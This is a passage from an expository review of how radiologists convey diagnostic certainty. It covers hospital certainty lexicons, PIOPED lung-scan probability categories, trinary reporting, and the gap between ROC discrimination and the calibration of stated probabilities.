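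Not every survey finds a large gap. Grant, O'Reilly and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Speaking the Same Language?*, compared 32 radiologists with 42 emergency physicians at the same institution and found a significant difference for only one of 18 phrases, "compatible with", which radiologists again read as stronger. A survey this small could easily miss modest differences. Emergency physicians may also read more scan reports than family doctors do, and so learn what local radiologists mean.

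Comparing groups can also hide disagreement between individuals. *Communication in radiology* (da Silva, Mendes and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey at a Brazilian cancer centre in which 56 radiologists and 50 referring physicians ranked ten terms from 1 (most against a diagnosis) to 10 (most in favour). The group averages were close. "Suggestive", for example, averaged 7.80 among radiologists and 7.59 among referring physicians. But agreement on the rankings was poor, with kappa values of 0.10 to 0.35. Radiologists gave "compatible" an average rank of 9.21, yet at least one of them ranked it 1.

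Ranking exaggerates the problem somewhat, because people who have to rank near-synonyms will disagree about the order. Lakhani and colleagues made the same criticism of an earlier ranking survey. Still, similar averages are little reassurance, because a patient's care depends on how one doctor reads one radiologist's phrase.

*Factors Impacting the Use of Terminology to Convey Diagnostic Certainty* identifies three phrases on which earlier research had found good agreement between radiologists and referring doctors: "diagnostic of", "represents" and "unlikely". Radiologists at the hospital it examined used certainty phrases in 2,071 of 5,598 abdominal reports, but only 119 of those reports contained one of the three. Switching to these phrases wouldn't be enough, because all three are near the ends of the probability scale and radiologists also need to express the probabilities in between.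 Grant and colleagues found no phrase that stood out as a specific way to convey a probability of about 50% or less.

### Two hospitals' lexicons

Hospitals can instead define the words they use. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York developed a list of five levels of certainty in 2009. Panicek and Hricak explain in *How sure are you, doctor?* (2016) that the hospital includes the list in every radiology report, so readers don't have to know it already. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston later introduced its own list, the diagnostic certainty scale. Hammer, Zhao and colleagues describe it in *Radiologist Reporting and Operational Management for Patients With Suspected COVID-19* (2020).

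| Memorial Sloan Kettering | Certainty | Brigham and Women's | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent with | Above 90% | Consistent with | Diagnosis already known |
| – | – | Most likely | Above 90% |
| Suspicious for, or probable | About 75% | Likely | 75% to 90% |
| Possible | About 50% | May represent | 25% to 75% |
| Less likely | About 25% | Unlikely | 5% to 25% |
| Unlikely | Below 10% | Very unlikely | Below 5% |

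The lists conflict, which could mislead a doctor who receives reports from both hospitals and doesn't know which definitions each one uses. "Unlikely" means below 10% in New York but can mean 20% in Boston. In New York, "consistent with" expresses a strong opinion about the images. In Boston, radiologists are supposed to use it when another test has already established the diagnosis, so it may reveal little about how strong the imaging evidence is.

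Some of the terms are also easy to misread. "Less likely" and "unlikely" are hard to tell apart without the percentages. The Brazilian radiologists ranked them 3.00 and 2.66 on average, though in another language. "Most likely" is ambiguous because it can mean the leading candidate on a list of possible diagnoses, which might have a probability of only 30% if there are five. The Boston scale reserves the phrase for probabilities above 90%.

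#### Did the New York lexicon help?

Memorial Sloan Kettering introduced its lexicon gradually over five years. Da Silva and colleagues report that radiologists had to adapt culturally and that experienced ones were less receptive, but that the lexicon eventually gained broad approval.

In *Value of a standardized lexicon for reporting levels of diagnostic certainty*, Wibmer, Vargas and colleagues (2014) examined how a five-level lexicon affected prostate MRI reports. They focused on whether cancer had grown through the capsule around the prostate, which surgeons want to know before they operate. Pathologists later examined the removed prostates, which provided a strong reference standard. Before adopting the lexicon, radiologists used 38 different terms for their certainty about this question in reports on 254 patients. Afterwards, in reports on 211 patients, they used the five standard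 levels 85.3% of the time.

The lexicon clearly reduced the number of terms, but the evidence for other benefits is weaker. The five levels had an AUC of 0.852, and Wibmer, Vargas and colleagues (2014) reported in a conference poster that spread through the capsule was more frequent at higher levels of certainty. Both results show that the levels ranked patients well, but not that the stated percentages were right. The researchers compared this AUC with figures from earlier publications, so the same radiologists may have done just as well with their 38 terms. They also didn't test whether surgeons understood the new reports better, which would have been the most direct test of a lexicon meant to improve communication.

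*The LELEX initiative to enhance cancer imaging communication* (Horvat, Moraes and colleagues, 2026) describes how a 27-member Brazilian panel adapted the New York lexicon for use across all cancers. Panel members compared a free-text report with a structured version for the same patient that used standard terms. More than 88% thought the structured version was better for guiding decisions. The versions also differed in layout, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the certainty terms.

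Radiologists can also be taught to hedge less, but this can make their reports less accurate. Zafar and colleagues held two training sessions at a hospital in Karachi. They counted 52 phrases of intermediate certainty in 40 reports before the training, 26 in 50 reports after the first session and 28 in 50 after the second. They describe this as an improvement in diagnostic confidence, but they didn't check the reports against a reference standard. If a radiologist who is 60% sure writes "consistent with", the report is clearer but overstates how sure the radiologist is.

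#### Did the Boston scale help?

Radiologists in Boston were slow to adopt the scale. In *Adoption of a diagnostic certainty scale in abdominal imaging*, Glazer, Budiawan and colleagues (2022) found that radiologists inserted it at the end of 3.6% of abdominal reports containing a certainty phrase one month after its introduction, and 40.1% by the end of the two-year study. The other 60% of these reports did not include the scale to explain words such as "unlikely" to the doctors reading them.

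In March 2020, the hospital's radiology department asked radiologists to write that findings "likely represent" or "may represent" COVID-19 when a patient had no confirmed diagnosis. Hammer and colleagues found that the disease was later diagnosed in 69 of 90 patients (77%) whose reports used "likely represent" and 174 of 271 (64%) whose reports used "may represent".

Both rates are within the stated ranges, as Hammer and colleagues point out. But, as with BI-RADS category 4B, the range for "may represent" is so wide that a rate could easily fall within it. The two phrases also separated the patients poorly, since their rates differed by only 13 percentage points. The rate for "may represent" may be high partly because radiologists were told not to mention COVID-19 if they thought it improbable, which would have removed many of the less likely cases.

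The rates also depended on who was scanned. Among patients with respiratory or infectious symptoms whose reports raised the possibility of COVID-19, 66% of those who had chest X-rays proved to have it, compared with 39% of those who had CT. Hammer and colleagues attribute this to hospital policy. Doctors ordered X-rays first when they suspected COVID-19, and often ordered CT when they suspected something else or a first swab was negative. So, as with the clot detector's scores, the same phrase can mean a different risk in different groups. MIT News reports that MIT researchers have since developed a way to check and improve the calibration of such phrases.

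### What "low probability" meant on a lung scan

Doctors who read ventilation-perfusion lung scans had used standard probability wording for decades before these lexicons. They use these scans to check for pulmonary embolism by comparing where air and blood go in the lungs. The patient inhales one radioactive substance to show the air and is injected with another to show the blood. A clot blocks blood but not air, so a region with air but no blood suggests an embolism. Many other lung diseases disturb both, which makes the scan harder to interpret. Doctors graded the probability of embolism as high, intermediate, low or very low, or graded the scan as normal.

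The main test of these categories was PIOPED, the Prospective Investigation of Pulmonary Embolism Diagnosis. *Value of the ventilation/perfusion scan in acute pulmonary embolism* (1990) reports its results. The researchers randomly selected 933 of 1,493 patients. Of those selected, 931 had the lung scan and 755 also had pulmonary angiography, in which doctors inject dye into the lung's arteries and look for clots on X-rays. Angiography was the main reference standard, and it showed an embolism in 251 of the 755 patients (33%).

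High-probability scans were strong evidence of an embolism. Of 116 patients with such a scan and a definitive angiogram, 102 (88%) had one. But only 41% of patients with embolisms had a high-probability scan. Most of the others had intermediate- or low-probability scans.

Of 322 patients with intermediate-probability scans and definitive angiograms, 105 (33%) had an embolism, the same rate as in the whole angiography group. An intermediate result therefore did not change the average patient's estimated risk. Such results were also very common. In *Sensitivity and Specificity of Perfusion Scintigraphy Combined with Chest Radiography*, Sostman, Miniati and colleagues (2008) report that 44.0% of scans in PIOPED were intermediate-probability and 32.6% were low-probability.

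Angiography and follow-up suggested that 12% of patients with low-probability scans had an embolism. "Low" was accurate compared with the other categories, but a doctor could easily take it to mean they could stop looking for a condition that can kill. A 12% risk is high to leave uninvestigated, and a 12% chance of breast cancer would be category 4B, for which the standard advice is a biopsy.

The label was even more misleading for patients whose doctors already strongly suspected a clot. The category came from the pattern on the scan, though "low probability" sounds like a conclusion about the patient. A patient's actual risk also depends on symptoms and history. The table shows how much the risk could vary with the doctor's estimate before the scan. The middle column has PIOPED's own rates. The other two apply the same changes in odds to patients whose doctors put the chance of an embolism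 at 10% or 80%.

| Scan result | 10% before the scan | 33% before the scan (PIOPED) | 80% before the scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| High probability | 62% | 88% | 98% |
| Intermediate probability | 10% | 33% | 80% |
| Low probability | 3% | 12% | 52% |

A low-probability scan divided the odds by about 3.7. A patient whose odds of embolism were 4 to 1 before the scan therefore has odds of about 1.1 to 1 after it, and is still slightly more likely than not to have an embolism despite the "low probability" report. These figures are rough because they assume that a given scan result is equally informative in all three groups, and because the 12% relies partly on follow-up while the 33% comes from angiography alone. But no plausible correction would make that patient's risk low.

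Doctors could in principle have done this calculation themselves by combining their own suspicion with the scan result. PIOPED found that combining the two settled the diagnosis for only a minority of patients, those whose clinical and scan findings were both clear and agreed with each other.

### Three answers instead of a probability

*Successful and safe implementation of a trinary interpretation and reporting strategy* (2011) says the probability categories were not well received or well understood by many clinicians. It reports what happened when a hospital replaced them with three possible answers: embolism present, no embolism, and nondiagnostic.

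Radiologists who simplified the categories did not all treat "low probability" the same way. Sostman and colleagues had also tested a three-way system, on scans from a later trial called PIOPED II, and two of their readers used criteria that put low-probability scans in the nondiagnostic group. The hospital in the 2011 study counted these scans as negative, because its earlier follow-up of emergency patients with low-probability, very-low-probability or normal scans had found a missed-clot rate of only 1.2%. A patient with the same scan could therefore be told "no embolism" under one system and "we can't tell" under the other.

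The size of the nondiagnostic group also affects how accurate a system appears. In the study by Sostman and colleagues, the two readers who used the PIOPED II criteria called 20.6% of scans nondiagnostic. Their sensitivity was 84.9% excluding those scans. Including them, the readers identified 220 of 338 embolisms (65%), counting each of the 169 patients with an embolism once per reader. Two other readers, who used different criteria, called no scans nondiagnostic and identified 272 of 338 (80%). They also agreed with each other more, with a kappa of 0.90 compared with 0.54. Some of the doubt in the first pair's reports therefore came from their criteria, since the second pair gave definite answers on the same scans with similar accuracy.

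The 2011 study compared six months of reports from before the hospital's March 2009 switch with six months of reports from after it. The study counted a clot as missed if a patient with a negative result had a pulmonary embolism or a deep vein thrombosis (a clot in a deep vein, usually in the leg) within three months.

| | Before: 778 scans | After: 664 scans |
|---|---|---|
| High probability, or embolism present | 38 (4.9%) | 56 (8.4%) |
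| Intermediate probability, or nondiagnostic | 39 (5.0%) | 23 (3.5%) |
| Low, very low or normal, or no embolism | 701 (90.1%) | 585 (88.1%) |
| Missed clots among negative results | 8 of 701 (1.14%) | 9 of 585 (1.5%) |

The difference in missed clots could easily be due to chance (p = 0.63), and patients in the two periods were similar in age and sex. The study is therefore decent evidence that the new wording didn't cause a large increase in missed clots at this hospital.

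The data don't rule out a smaller increase in the rate of missed clots. With so few missed clots, they are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.9 percentage points to a rise of about 1.7, which would more than double the original rate. One of the eight missed clots before the switch was a pulmonary embolism, compared with four of the nine after it. Those numbers are too small to support a conclusion, but they offer little reassurance.

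The low miss rate also depended on the hospital's patients. Before the switch, clots turned up within three months in 1.51% of patients with low-probability scans, compared with 12% in PIOPED. The two studies looked for clots differently, and angiography can reveal some that would never have caused symptoms. But the hospital also seems to have scanned many more people who were unlikely to have an embolism. A hospital with sicker patients couldn't safely assume the same result from calling low-probability scans negative.

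A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of the new wording from that of anything else that changed in March 2009. The first period covered autumn and winter, and the second spring and summer. The hospital did fewer scans in the second period, so doctors may have been selecting patients differently. The share of positive results rose from 4.9% to 8.4%, more than chance would readily explain. Perhaps more patients had embolisms, or perhaps radiologists who could no longer write "intermediate probability" called some doubtful scans positive. If so, some patients may have taken blood thinners they didn't need, and a count of missed clots would not reveal that harm. A randomized comparison that tracked both missed clots and false positives could have distinguished these explanations.

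The 2011 study concludes that three-way reporting makes communication clearer. That is plausible, because "no embolism" answers the referring doctor's question. But the published comparison covers scan results and later clots, and doesn't measure whether doctors understood the new reports better than the old ones.

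## What did ROC studies measure, and what did they leave out?

If radiologists report more positive scans after a change, as they did in the 2011 lung-scan study, they may simply have become more willing to call a doubtful scan positive. Sensitivity and specificity can't separate a reader's skill from that willingness, because both measures change with it. Radiologists borrowed receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis from radar research to separate the two, and researchers have used it for decades to compare readers, scanners and software.

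### Skill and threshold

In *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis*, Metz (2006) describes two radiologists who are equally good at reading mammograms. One recommends a biopsy at the slightest hint of abnormality, while the other waits for stronger signs. The first finds more cancers but also sends more healthy women for biopsies. The first would therefore look better on sensitivity and the second on specificity, even though they are equally skilled.

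Engineers developed ROC analysis in the early 1950s to measure how well radar operators could tell aircraft from noise. Psychologists, including John Swets, then used the underlying signal detection theory to study human perception, and Lee Lusted brought it into medicine in the 1960s and early 1970s. In the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Lusted described the ROC curve as a way to separate the detectability of a signal from everything else that goes into a decision.

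*Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Detection Performance in Medicine* (Metz, Starr and Lusted, 1976) sets out the central assumption of ROC studies, which is that a reader forms some degree of confidence that disease is present and calls the scan positive only if that confidence exceeds a "confidence threshold". The right threshold depends on how common the disease is and how bad each kind of error would be. Readers may shift their thresholds without noticing, so a new scanner can appear more sensitive just because readers call its images positive at lower confidence.

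The usual diagram shows two overlapping bell curves along a scale of confidence, one for healthy patients and one for patients with the disease, with the threshold as a vertical line across both. In Metz's illustration, a fairly strict threshold gives a sensitivity of about 50% and a specificity of about 95%. A laxer threshold would raise sensitivity and lower specificity, but it wouldn't change how much the curves overlap, which depends on the reader's skill, the quality of the images and the difficulty of the cases.

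### Drawing the curve

Researchers usually measure a reader's performance at every threshold by asking for ratings, because a reader who repeated the study several times would start to remember the cases. Suppose a radiologist reads scans from 100 patients with a disease and 100 without it, and rates each scan from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). The table shows invented results. In the last two columns, scans with the given rating or higher count as positive.

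| Rating | With the disease | Without it | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 2 | 45% | 2% |
| 4 | 25 | 8 | 70% | 10% |
| 3 | 15 | 15 | 85% | 25% |
| 2 | 10 | 30 | 95% | 55% |
| 1 | 5 | 45 | 100% | 100% |

The ROC curve plots the false-positive rate horizontally and the sensitivity vertically. It starts in the bottom left corner, where the reader calls no cases positive. The strictest threshold gives the point (0.02, 0.45), the next gives (0.10, 0.70), and each looser threshold adds another point. The curve ends in the top right corner, where the reader calls every case positive.

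If straight lines join the points, the area under each segment is its width times its average height. The total is 0.02 × 0.225 + 0.08 × 0.575 + 0.15 × 0.775 + 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.45 × 0.975 = 0.8755, so the AUC is about 0.88.

Comparing patients in pairs gives the same number. There are 10,000 ways to pair a patient who has the disease with one who doesn't. The patient with the disease has the higher rating in 8,235 pairs and the lower rating in 725, and the two patients are tied in 1,040. Counting each tie as half gives 8,755 out of 10,000. The AUC is therefore the probability that the reader ranks a random pair correctly, with ties settled by a coin toss.

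Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this equivalence to radiologists using one reader's ratings of CT images from 109 patients with neurological problems. Counting pairs gave 0.893, exactly the area under the ROC curve when its points were joined by straight lines. A smooth curve fitted to the same ratings gave 0.911 because it rose slightly above those lines. Both figures are uncertain with so few patients, and the standard error of 0.032 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.83 to 0.96.

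### Same area, half the probability

Counting pairs uses only the order of the ratings, so dividing every probability in the ovarian tumour model by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged. Applying any other strictly increasing function to the ratings would also leave the AUC unchanged, because the higher rating in each pair would stay higher and tied ratings would stay tied.

Chakraborty's *Chapter 4 Ratings Paradigm*, part of an online textbook, treats ratings as ordered labels that could just as well be letters. He objects to studies that average them, including one that reported a rise in average confidence for diseased cases. One reader's 4 may not mean the same as another's, and the step from 3 to 4 may not equal the step from 4 to 5.

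Because of this property, the AUC cannot show whether stated probabilities are accurate. Suppose two radiologists sort the same 200 patients into the same five groups as before, but each now states a probability of disease for each group.

| Group | Patients | With the disease | First radiologist states | Second radiologist states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47 | 45 (96%) | 96% | 48% |
| 4 | 33 | 25 (76%) | 76% | 38% |
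| 3 | 30 | 15 (50%) | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 40 | 10 (25%) | 25% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 50 | 5 (10%) | 10% | 5% |

The first radiologist is perfectly calibrated and the second always states half the true probability, but both have an AUC of 0.88. If doctors treat everyone whose stated risk is above 60%, they will treat 80 of the first radiologist's patients, 70 of whom have the disease, and none of the second radiologist's patients.

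ROC studies measure discrimination, not calibration. A high AUC means that the reader was usually more suspicious of patients who had the disease than of those who didn't. It doesn't show that the reader's confidence was justified, though researchers often call the ratings "confidence scores", which makes that easy to assume.

Even the first radiologist's percentages, like the clot detector's scores, would be too high in most clinics, because half the patients in the study had the disease. Reader studies often include a far higher proportion of patients with disease than a clinic would see. In principle this doesn't bias the AUC, because the sensitivity and the false-positive rate come from separate groups of patients. But it makes these studies a poor test of the probabilities radiologists would state in practice. Researchers have to compare those probabilities with outcomes directly.

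Ordinary ROC analysis also ignores location. As Metz and colleagues point out, a reader can miss a tumour, mistake normal tissue elsewhere for one, and still get credit for a true positive. They developed a curve that gives credit only when the reader also marks the right place. Later versions allow several marks per image, though their results depend on how close a mark has to be to count.

### Why both readers and cases count

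A study of one reader shows little about radiologists in general, so most comparisons of imaging techniques now use several readers who interpret the same cases. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* (Mallett, Halligan and colleagues, 2014) describes the usual features of this multi-reader, multi-case design. Often, each radiologist reads every case with both techniques, in random order and without knowing who has the disease. Researchers commonly leave at least a month between the two readings of a case so that the radiologist is less likely to remember it.

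Ten radiologists who each read 100 cases produce 1,000 readings, but the readings are not independent, because an obvious tumour is easy for all ten readers and a skilled reader does well on all 100 cases. Metz suggests imagining that another laboratory repeats the experiment with different radiologists and different cases. A statistical test should therefore allow for both kinds of variation. If it allows only for variation between readers, its conclusion applies to radiologists in general, but only for those particular cases.

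Ignoring variation between cases can make a study seem much more precise than it is. Suppose the choice of cases makes a study's average AUC vary with a standard deviation of 0.03, and individual readers vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.04. Ignoring other sources of variation, five readers give a standard error of √(0.03² + 0.04²/5), or 0.035. Fifty readers reduce it only to 0.031, because they all read the same cases. If researchers left out the variation from cases, they would calculate a standard error of 0.006 with fifty readers, and might mistake a quirk of the cases for a real advantage. Comparing two techniques on the same patients reduces this problem, but a few cases may still happen to suit one technique.

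The reference standard can be another source of variation when it consists of human opinions. Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, estimated how often an AI would agree with a new pathologist about 1,144 locations on microscope images of breast cancer. The raw agreement was about 55%, but estimates ranged from about 41% to 65% depending on assumptions about how the pathologists' labels arose. An ordinary multi-reader analysis that treats the labels as the truth would omit that uncertainty.

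### Confidence scores that were mostly zero

Mallett and colleagues re-examined a study of CT colonography, a CT scan of the bowel used to look for polyps, which can turn into cancer. Ten radiologists had read scans from 107 patients, 60 of whom had polyps, with and without software that marked suspicious spots. They reported polyps as they would in the clinic and also gave each suspected polyp a confidence score from 1 to 100, which the researchers needed for the ROC curves. Scores below 25 were only for abnormalities that were probably not polyps.

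The radiologists rarely used those lower scores. A normal bowel has many irregularities, so scoring them all was impractical, and when radiologists thought they saw a polyp, they tended to be confident. The researchers entered a zero for every patient without a score, and zero became every radiologist's most common score. Only 15% to 47% of the patients influenced the shape of each radiologist's curve.

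False positives were also scarce. Without the software, the median reader had only two false positives among the 107 patients, so the observed points were bunched at the left edge of the graph and a computer program had to extrapolate the rest of the curve. One reader's AUC was 0.737 when calculated by counting pairs, but 0.922 and 0.952 when calculated with two standard curve-fitting programs. Those gaps are much larger than the difference of about 0.07 that published comparisons of two tests typically find.

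Changing two scores could also change the AUC substantially. One reader, using the software, gave scores of 40 and 50 to two patients without polyps and had an AUC of 0.84. When Mallett and colleagues changed both scores to 70, the AUC rose to 0.96. This is the wrong direction, because raising the scores of patients without polyps can only lower an AUC calculated by counting pairs, or leave it unchanged.

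The table shows how five readers' performance changed when they used the software. If the readers had given only yes-or-no answers, counting pairs would have given an AUC equal to the average of sensitivity and specificity. The fourth column shows how that AUC would have changed.

| Reader | Sensitivity (points) | Specificity (points) | Average (points) | Fitted AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +4 | +2 | Rose |
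| 2 | +21 | −15 | +3 | Fell |
| 3 | +22 | −11 | +5.5 | Fell |
| 4 | +13 | −4 | +4.5 | Fell |
| 5 | +21 | −8 | +6.5 | Rose |

The simpler measure improved for all five readers, while the fitted AUC fell for three of them. This suggests that much of the trouble came from curve fitting rather than from ranking patients. Mallett and colleagues chose these five readers to illustrate the problems, so the table doesn't show how common such reversals are.

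Metz defends ROC analysis by arguing that scores don't need to follow bell curves, because curve fitting requires only that some order-preserving rescaling would give them roughly that shape. This is a good answer for many odd-looking scales, but no such rescaling can separate identical zeros. Chakraborty adds that researchers can always compute the area under the straight segments, and that newer fitting methods can handle data with no false positives. These methods address the unstable curves but don't make the zeros more informative.

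Another reply is that the software may only have made radiologists readier to report polyps, moving them along the same curve without improving their discrimination. Mallett and colleagues answer that a microscope also changes the point at which people can detect abnormal cells, and nobody considers that irrelevant. The reply matters if telling radiologists to be less cautious would achieve the same result for free. But a hospital deciding whether to use the software needs to know how many more polyps its radiologists would find and how many more healthy patients they would send for a colonoscopy, and the AUC doesn't provide either number.

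*Disadvantages of using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (Halligan, Altman and Mallett, 2015) proposes using net benefit instead, which weighs correct detections against false alarms. Metz and colleagues proposed a similar calculation in 1976 because the curve shows the available trade-offs but not which one to choose.

In the invented five-point study, lowering the threshold from 4 to 3 raises both the sensitivity and the false-positive rate by 15 points. Among 10,000 people with a disease prevalence of 3%, that means 45 more detections and 1,455 more false alarms. The change is worthwhile only if one detection is worth more than about 32 false alarms. Mallett and colleagues cite research in which women would accept 500 false positives to find one more breast cancer. Metz warns that people struggle to agree on such values, which is why researchers rarely use measures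 that need them. The AUC can be calculated without agreeing on these values, but it builds in a trade-off that patients might not accept.

### What were readers rating?

An ROC curve can also look normal when readers mean different things by their confidence scores. Mallett and colleagues cite work by Harrington, who asked radiologists to define "high confidence" and collected ten interpretations. Some radiologists meant that the image quality was good, which is closer to trust in the examination than to the probability of disease. Others meant that the finding was obvious or familiar. In the colonography study, confidence scores were also associated with polyp size, so some readers may have been partly scoring size.

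Some researchers have suggested training readers to spread their scores across the whole scale, so that the statistical methods work better. Mallett and colleagues, like the imaging researcher David Gur, worry that readers trained this way may no longer behave as they do in the clinic. In several of Gur's studies of well-defined abnormalities, more than 90% of scores were usually at the extremes of the scale, above 89 or below 11. If radiologists are nearly always sure whether an abnormality is there, the middle scores they give when asked to use the whole scale may not mean much.

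Researchers also disagree about how fine the scale should be. Metz favoured nearly continuous scales, such as 0 to 100. Chakraborty prefers six points, partly because of experiments from the 1950s in which people heard single tones and tried to identify each by number. Their answers conveyed about 2.3 bits of information per tone, equivalent to identifying about five tones without error. Judging a scan involves many more features than judging a tone, so this limit may not apply to radiologists. Chakraborty found no study of how many levels they can use.

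On his six-point scale, readers decide whether the patient has the disease and rate their confidence in that answer as low, medium or high. This seems better than asking only for a score from 0 to 100, because it records an explicit decision alongside the rating. It still doesn't yield a probability that researchers can check against outcomes.

### Can BI-RADS categories replace the scores?

In *BI-RADS Data Should Not Be Used to Estimate ROC Curves* (2010), Jiang and Metz argue that ROC curves estimated from BI-RADS categories are unreliable for screening mammography. Using these categories would avoid inventing a scale for the study, because radiologists already assign them in their daily work. Jiang and Metz showed the problem by making hypothetical changes to one study's results, and they called for ways to record confidence on a true ordered scale.

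Part of the dispute concerns a 2004 study in which Barlow and colleagues put the categories in the order below. Chakraborty reproduces this order with the counts. "3+" means probably benign with immediate follow-up.

| Category | Mammograms | Cancers | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 356,030 | 296 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 56,614 | 81 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 8,692 | 65 | 7.48 |
| 3+ | 3,094 | 45 | 14.54 |
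| 0 | 42,823 | 1,381 | 32.25 |
| 4 | 2,022 | 335 | 165.68 |
| 5 | 237 | 199 | 839.66 |

Chakraborty says that Jiang and Metz object that this order confuses the cancer rate with the radiologist's confidence. In their view, categories 1 and 2 both mean no suspicion of cancer, so they shouldn't count as different levels. Chakraborty replies that a category 2 report at least describes a finding, and that the cancer rate was higher in category 2 than in category 1. He thinks researchers should order clinical categories by their observed cancer rates, particularly when they have this much data.

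The order of the categories makes little difference to the pooled figures. Counting pairs in the table gives an AUC of 0.885. Merging categories 1 and 2 reduces it to 0.880, and moving category 0 to just above category 2 reduces it to 0.875. Individual radiologists are harder to assess because some use very few categories. In *Rating scales for observer performance studies* (2010), Nishikawa, Jiang and Metz found that two of eight radiologists used only categories 0, 1 and 2. BI-RADS and a nine-point scale gave similar AUCs, but the confidence intervals were substantially narrower with the nine-point scale.

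Jiang and Metz have the stronger argument if the goal is to measure suspicion. In the Barlow data, 57% of the cancers were in category 0, where the radiologist had asked for more images instead of giving an estimate. Ordering the categories by cancer rate shows how informative they are to someone who already knows the outcomes, not how worried the radiologist was. But a special research scale can fail too. Chakraborty points to a trial of about 50,000 women in which a seven-point scale produced implausibly shaped ROC curves for film mammography.

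In *Comparison of strain and shear wave elastography for qualitative and quantitative assessment* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2018), four radiologists rated 108 breast masses using both BI-RADS and a separate cancer probability scale. With ordinary ultrasound, agreement was only fair for BI-RADS (kappa 0.246) but excellent for the probability scale (intraclass correlation 0.867). These statistics aren't directly comparable, because near agreement raises the intraclass correlation but not an ordinary kappa. Adding images of tissue stiffness raised the AUC from 0.764 to as much as 0.839. The published results cover ranking and agreement on the probability scale, but not whether the stated probabilities matched the share of masses that were cancer.

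### From the laboratory to the clinic

Readers in an experiment may also use different thresholds from those they use at work. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, and *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* treats this prevalence effect as a shift in the decision threshold. Such a shift can leave the AUC unchanged. In a study where half the patients have the disease, the radiologist in the five-point example might call ratings of 4 and 5 positive, for a sensitivity of 70%. If the same radiologist called only a 5 positive in a screening clinic, sensitivity would fall to 45%, but the ROC curve would be the same.

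The effect is hard to remove. Most of the interventions the same researchers tried in the laboratory, mainly with baggage X-rays, did not work. A burst of practice with many targets and full feedback, followed by the normal task with few targets, did seem to help. Some evidence suggests that it also helps at airports, but the researchers had not had the chance to try it in radiology.

Radiologists in a laboratory also know that nobody's treatment depends on their answers. Chakraborty describes a 2008 study in which Gur and colleagues compared radiologists' original clinical readings of mammograms with their later laboratory readings of the same cases. The radiologists did better in the clinic, which Chakraborty attributes to the higher stakes for the patient and for the radiologist's reputation. An AUC from a reader study may therefore understate how well radiologists perform at work, which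 could make software look better by comparison.

Chakraborty still defends laboratory studies as the closest practical substitute for clinical trials, which are hard to run and involve many factors researchers can't control. Reader studies use real images, real radiologists and the whole imaging system. The defence is most convincing when a study compares two techniques, since the laboratory setting may lower performance with both by a similar amount. Even then, as Chakraborty acknowledges, researchers are assuming that laboratory results track clinical performance.

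## How well do radiologists' stated probabilities match the outcomes?

Few researchers have asked radiologists for probabilities and then counted how often the disease was present. Most reader studies collect ratings for an ROC curve instead. One of the best direct tests is still PIOPED, the trial of lung scans for pulmonary embolism. Its readers gave each patient a percentage probability of embolism as well as a category label, and the percentages were more informative.

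### Percentages from lung-scan experts

Gottschalk, Juni and colleagues call PIOPED the largest study of how accurately lung scans diagnose acute pulmonary embolism (*Ventilation-perfusion scintigraphy in the PIOPED study. Part I. Data collection and tabulation*). The trial's nuclear medicine specialists later compared the readers' percentage probabilities of embolism with the angiograms of 731 patients whose results were definite. Each percentage was the average of two estimates, which reflected the readers' overall impression of the scan.

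| Experts' estimate | Patients | With an embolism | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10.9% | 195 | 19 | 10% |
| 11 to 20.9% | 172 | 32 | 19% |
| 21 to 35.9% | 138 | 39 | 28% |
| 39 to 64.9% | 102 | 53 | 52% |
| 65 to 79.9% | 17 | 12 | 71% |
| 80 to 89.9% | 35 | 30 | 86% |
| 90 to 100% | 72 | 66 | 92% |

All seven observed shares are within the stated ranges. If we take the middle of each range as the experts' estimate, the expected calibration error is about 0.02, meaning they were off by roughly two percentage points on average. They also ranked patients fairly well, with an AUC of 0.82 calculated by counting pairs in the table. BI-RADS category 4B passes a similar check, but it spans 40 percentage points, while these ranges span at most 26.

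The experts' percentages helped most in the middle of the scale. The average patient's risk was 33% both before and after an "intermediate probability" scan result, but the experts' middle estimates separated a group with a 28% risk from one with a 52% risk.

The evidence is weaker at the bottom of the scale, where doctors decide whether to stop investigating. The observed embolism rate in the lowest group was 10%. If the experts' average estimate for that group was 5%, embolisms were about twice as common as they thought, yet the result would still appear as a match in the table. The 10% may also be too high, because many patients with low-probability scans left the study before angiography. Among patients with low- or very-low-probability scans, 15% of those who had angiograms had an embolism, but the rate falls to 11% when patients without angiograms are included and classified by follow-up.

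### Where the written rules were wrong

PIOPED's categories came from written rules about patterns on the scan. The specialists also checked these rules against the angiograms, taking "low" to mean a risk of up to 19%, "intermediate" 20% to 79% and "high" 80% or more. They admitted these limits were somewhat arbitrary. In the table below, a mismatch is an area that gets air but no blood, and a matched defect is an area that gets neither. Each lung has several segments, and a moderate defect covers 25% to 75% of one.

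| Pattern on the scan | Category under the rules | With an embolism |
|---|---|---|
| One moderate mismatch | Low | 10 of 28 (36%) |
| One matched defect of limited size | Low | 5 of 21 (24%) |
| Matched defects too extensive for "low" | Intermediate | 4 of 29 (14%) |
| Mismatches adding up to 2 segments | High | 5 of 7 (71%) |
| Mismatches adding up to 2.5 segments | High | 10 of 10 (100%) |

The clearest mistake was classing a single moderate mismatch as "low". Its 95% confidence interval, 18% to 54%, barely overlaps the "low" range, so the specialists moved it to "intermediate". With less evidence, they also moved single matched defects to a higher category and extensive matched defects to a lower one. They left two segments of mismatch as borderline for "high" because seven patients were too few to decide the category.

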